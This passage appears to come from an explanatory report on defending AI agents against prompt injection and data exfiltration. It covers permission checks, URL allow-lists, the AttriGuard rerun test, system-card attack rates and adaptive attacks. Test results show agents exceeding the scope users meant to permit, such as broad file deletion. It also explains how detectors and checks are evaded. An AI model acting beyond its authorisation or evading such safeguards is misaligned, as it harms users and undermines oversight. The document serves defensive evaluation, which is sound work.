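OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to review and seven were refused. Codex found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three. In tests with synthetic injections, the reviewer refused 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included deletion and tampering, but the researchers attribute most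 of the drop to misses that weren't serious. People and automated attackers also sometimes misled the reviewer, and the researchers don't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

An outside test of both products gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 software tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as a request to delete old files that did not specify only the user's own. When agents went beyond what the user had meant to permit, Claude Code's check approved 54% of those actions, Alibaba's Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%.

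For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor any tool output stated the rule the agent broke, so the checks could hardly have enforced it. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checks approved only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. Codex's check still approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

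None of these actions came from an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same gap whenever an owner's request is as broad as "deal with the mail".

Hiding tool outputs from the check can also hide information it needs. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure and found that checks with clear rules approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Codex's check reads tool outputs, which gives it this information but also exposes it to whatever a stranger has written there.

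### Controlling what leaves

An outgoing control can work without any judgement about why the agent is sending something. For instance, a firm's mail program could block attachments to any address the firm has never written to. New clients would then wait for their first contract until the owner added their address.

Lists of approved websites are less reliable. As OpenAI explained in January 2026, many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link to an approved site can lead to an attacker's. An approved site may also host pages that anyone can create, as Hugging Face did in the Claude Code leak. Strict lists also produce many warnings, and OpenAI worries that people will learn to click through them without thinking.

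OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds an index of public web addresses. When an agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically, the system looks up the full address in the index. If the address is there, it was already public and is unlikely to contain private data from the conversation, so the agent can load it. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. A harmless page that is too new or obscure to be in the index will also trigger the warning.

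In March, OpenAI said the wider safeguard, Safe Url, detects when information learned in a conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The safeguard also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its research agent. Neither post gives a rate of misses or false alarms.

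This control covers only data hidden in a web address, so an agent that can send email needs a separate one. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that limited leakage remains possible, and that OpenAI's own developers may not all know to apply the control to new features.

Images and link previews need the same attention because software often loads them without a click. OpenAI added a check on images to ChatGPT in December 2023. Willison (2023) welcomed it but found it "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites. As Willison (2024) noted, an app that posts messages to Slack can simply turn off link previews for its own messages. Readers then lose only a title and a thumbnail.

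Other controls scan outgoing text for passwords and access keys, which often have recognisable formats. A client contract is harder to detect because it has no such format, and a summary of one might share few exact words with the original. Anthropic points out that the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another, so Claude Code now checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there.

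### How rules and detectors fail

A fixed rule, such as a list of approved recipients, allows or blocks the same actions however persuasive the attacker's text is. If its author overlooked a case, the rule fails every time that case comes up until someone corrects it. Anthropic's approval of Hugging Face was a mistake of this kind. Such a gap can be simple to close once a developer understands it.

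Many sensible rules depend on meaning, which a simple pattern can't express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with its built-in controls. An automated count suggested that those controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human checks indicated the true share was lower. For example, a control can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because no permission pattern inspects a file's contents.

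A learned detector can attempt such judgements and may recognise an attack nobody has described before. But its developer can't list in advance the inputs it will misclassify, and an attacker with enough attempts can search for one. After retraining on that input, the detector may still misclassify similar ones.

Products often combine fixed rules with learned classifiers. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, now has "hard deny" rules for actions it should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside. The rules fix what happens to such an action, but a learned classifier still has to recognise it.

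### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard tests whether the agent would have made a tool call if nothing it read had told it to. When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns the same model with the same user request and earlier actions, but with tool outputs that another model has rewritten. The rewrite keeps names, amounts and other facts but weakens anything that works as a command, turning an instruction into a statement that the text contains one.

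If the second run proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task. If the second run uses the tool but changes details such as the recipient, another model judges whether the original call still fits the request. For example, when the firm's owner asks only for a summary of new mail, the second run shouldn't propose sending a contract, so AttriGuard should block that call.

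He and colleagues define the *control effect* of tool outputs on a call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p* is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the real outputs, and *p*₀ is the probability if those outputs could inform the agent but not steer it. If both are 90%, the control effect is zero. If *p*₀ is only 0.9%, it is log 100, or about 4.6, and the tool outputs are probably driving the call. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on whether the call survives one rerun.

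No attack from four public AgentDojo sets succeeded against AttriGuard on any of four models. But He and colleagues had removed 62 of the 944 test cases as outside its purpose. AttriGuard doesn't try to stop attacks that only change the agent's answer, so a hostile email could still distort the summary an agent gives its owner. It also doesn't try to stop attacks when the user has told the agent to do whatever an outside text says.

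The researchers then tested the defence against an adaptive attacker that had full knowledge of it and 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded against an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Public attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, which also compares two runs | 0% | 82.0% |
| PIGuard, a separate classifier | 4.9% | 52.5% |
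| A language model that deletes suspicious passages | 0% | 29.5% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard's 6.6% is four scenarios out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 16%. The measured rate didn't rise when the attacker had 500 attempts. On Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, it was 9.8%. AttriGuard also lengthened the average task with Gemini from 11 seconds to 32, although CaMeL took 165.

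Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) object in *Influence Is Not Authority* that a legitimate action can also depend on a tool output. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number with a tool. The number then influences the payment, but the user chose the recipient. A test of influence may confuse this payment with an attack that changes the recipient to Mallory.

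In 24 matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Its final judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised actions that reached it, but 57.5% of unauthorised actions were allowed automatically before that stage, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues had agents run 14 tasks to the end. With conflicting outside text present, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. This live test is closer to actual use but covers few tasks. The matched cases suggest that AttriGuard might often stop the small firm's assistant from sending a contract if it had to look up the recipient's address.

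### Results with safeguards on

The July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for the same tests with safeguards off and on. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probe with an action check, while the other tests added only the probe. All results below are with thinking on. The numbers in brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

| Test | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
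|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, probe and action check | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser, probe and action check | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Coding, probe only | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding, probe only | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Coding, probe only | Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Operating a screen, probe only | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
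| Operating a screen, probe only | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

The probe cut successful coding attacks on the two Opus models by about two-thirds but made little difference to Mythos 5. It also helped less when Opus 4.8 operated a screen. Successful attacks fell much more in the browser test, which suggests that the action check caused most of that drop, although Anthropic didn't report the two layers' effects separately and the tests used different attacks.

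Safeguards were much weaker a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the original safeguards in its browser extension reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. In February 2026, an attacker allowed 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 while it operated a screen succeeded against 78.6% of targets without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reported that Opus 4.8's own system card in May gave a success rate of 0.5% with safeguards in the browser test. By July, that rate was 0.08%. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% both times, so the safeguards had probably improved, though the 0.5% and 0.08% rates represent only about six successful attacks and one, respectively.

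Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Anthropic reports that in auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded. But even without safeguards, attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 across the three models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

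Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review. The success rate with review was about 31% of the rate without it, far more than OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate on synthetic injections would suggest. However, the two tests used different attacks and product versions, and OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these success rates.

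Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to paid testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Such a check is likely to be an improvement for an owner who approves almost everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What zero successes can rule out

The browser result for Opus 5 is zero successes in 1,290 attempts, ten at each of 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.23%. The test therefore gives reasonable grounds for ruling out a rate above that.

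Successes tend to cluster by scenario, however, so the more cautious calculation counts each scenario once:

(1 − *q*)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 2.3%

Here *q* is the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts. The test therefore can't rule out a weakness in one task out of fifty.

Zero successes on Opus 5 are also weaker evidence about the safeguards than one success on Opus 4.8, because only about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. If the safeguards had faced 48 otherwise successful attacks and stopped them all, their miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. For Opus 4.8, successes fell from about 406 without safeguards to one with them, which suggests a miss rate well below 1%. All these limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

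### Attackers who adapt to the filter

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who defeated most of them. Four of the defences were separate detectors, of which three let through over 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. A competition with more than 500 entrants also produced successful attacks against every defence it included.

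The detectors missed many attacks because the text looked harmless out of context, and making them stricter would have blocked more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem in their tests, so having many layers of detection is not by itself a reason to trust a 2026 product.

There are better reasons to expect current products to do well. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers trained on known attacks, and the researchers' automated attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger emailing the firm would not get those scores from its assistant, though they could practise on their own account. The underlying models have also become harder to hijack. Auto mode's action check never reads the hostile text, so an attacker can influence it only through the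 tool calls the agent makes.

That separation makes an attack harder, but the two layers aren't fully independent. The coding result for Opus 5 suggests that the probe misses 32% of attacks, and the action check missed 5.7% in Anthropic's test of synthetic data theft. If those rates held and the misses were unrelated, 1.8% of attacks would pass both. The misses are probably related, though, because the probe may classify a request as harmless when the requested action fits the user's task, and the action check may then classify the resulting tool call as authorised.

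The published attack success rates of zero don't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapts to it. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The coding results with the probe came from the older version of Shade, and the newer version later proved far stronger against Opus 5 without injection safeguards.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran the closest thing to an adaptive test of auto mode. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the action check in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those new attacks, the stronger check caught about half of the ones the original check had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the original had caught. Across all the attacks, both those Anthropic had seen and those it hadn't, the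 miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, which most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* did not achieve. But Apollo wrote the new attacks before seeing how the stronger check would respond to them.
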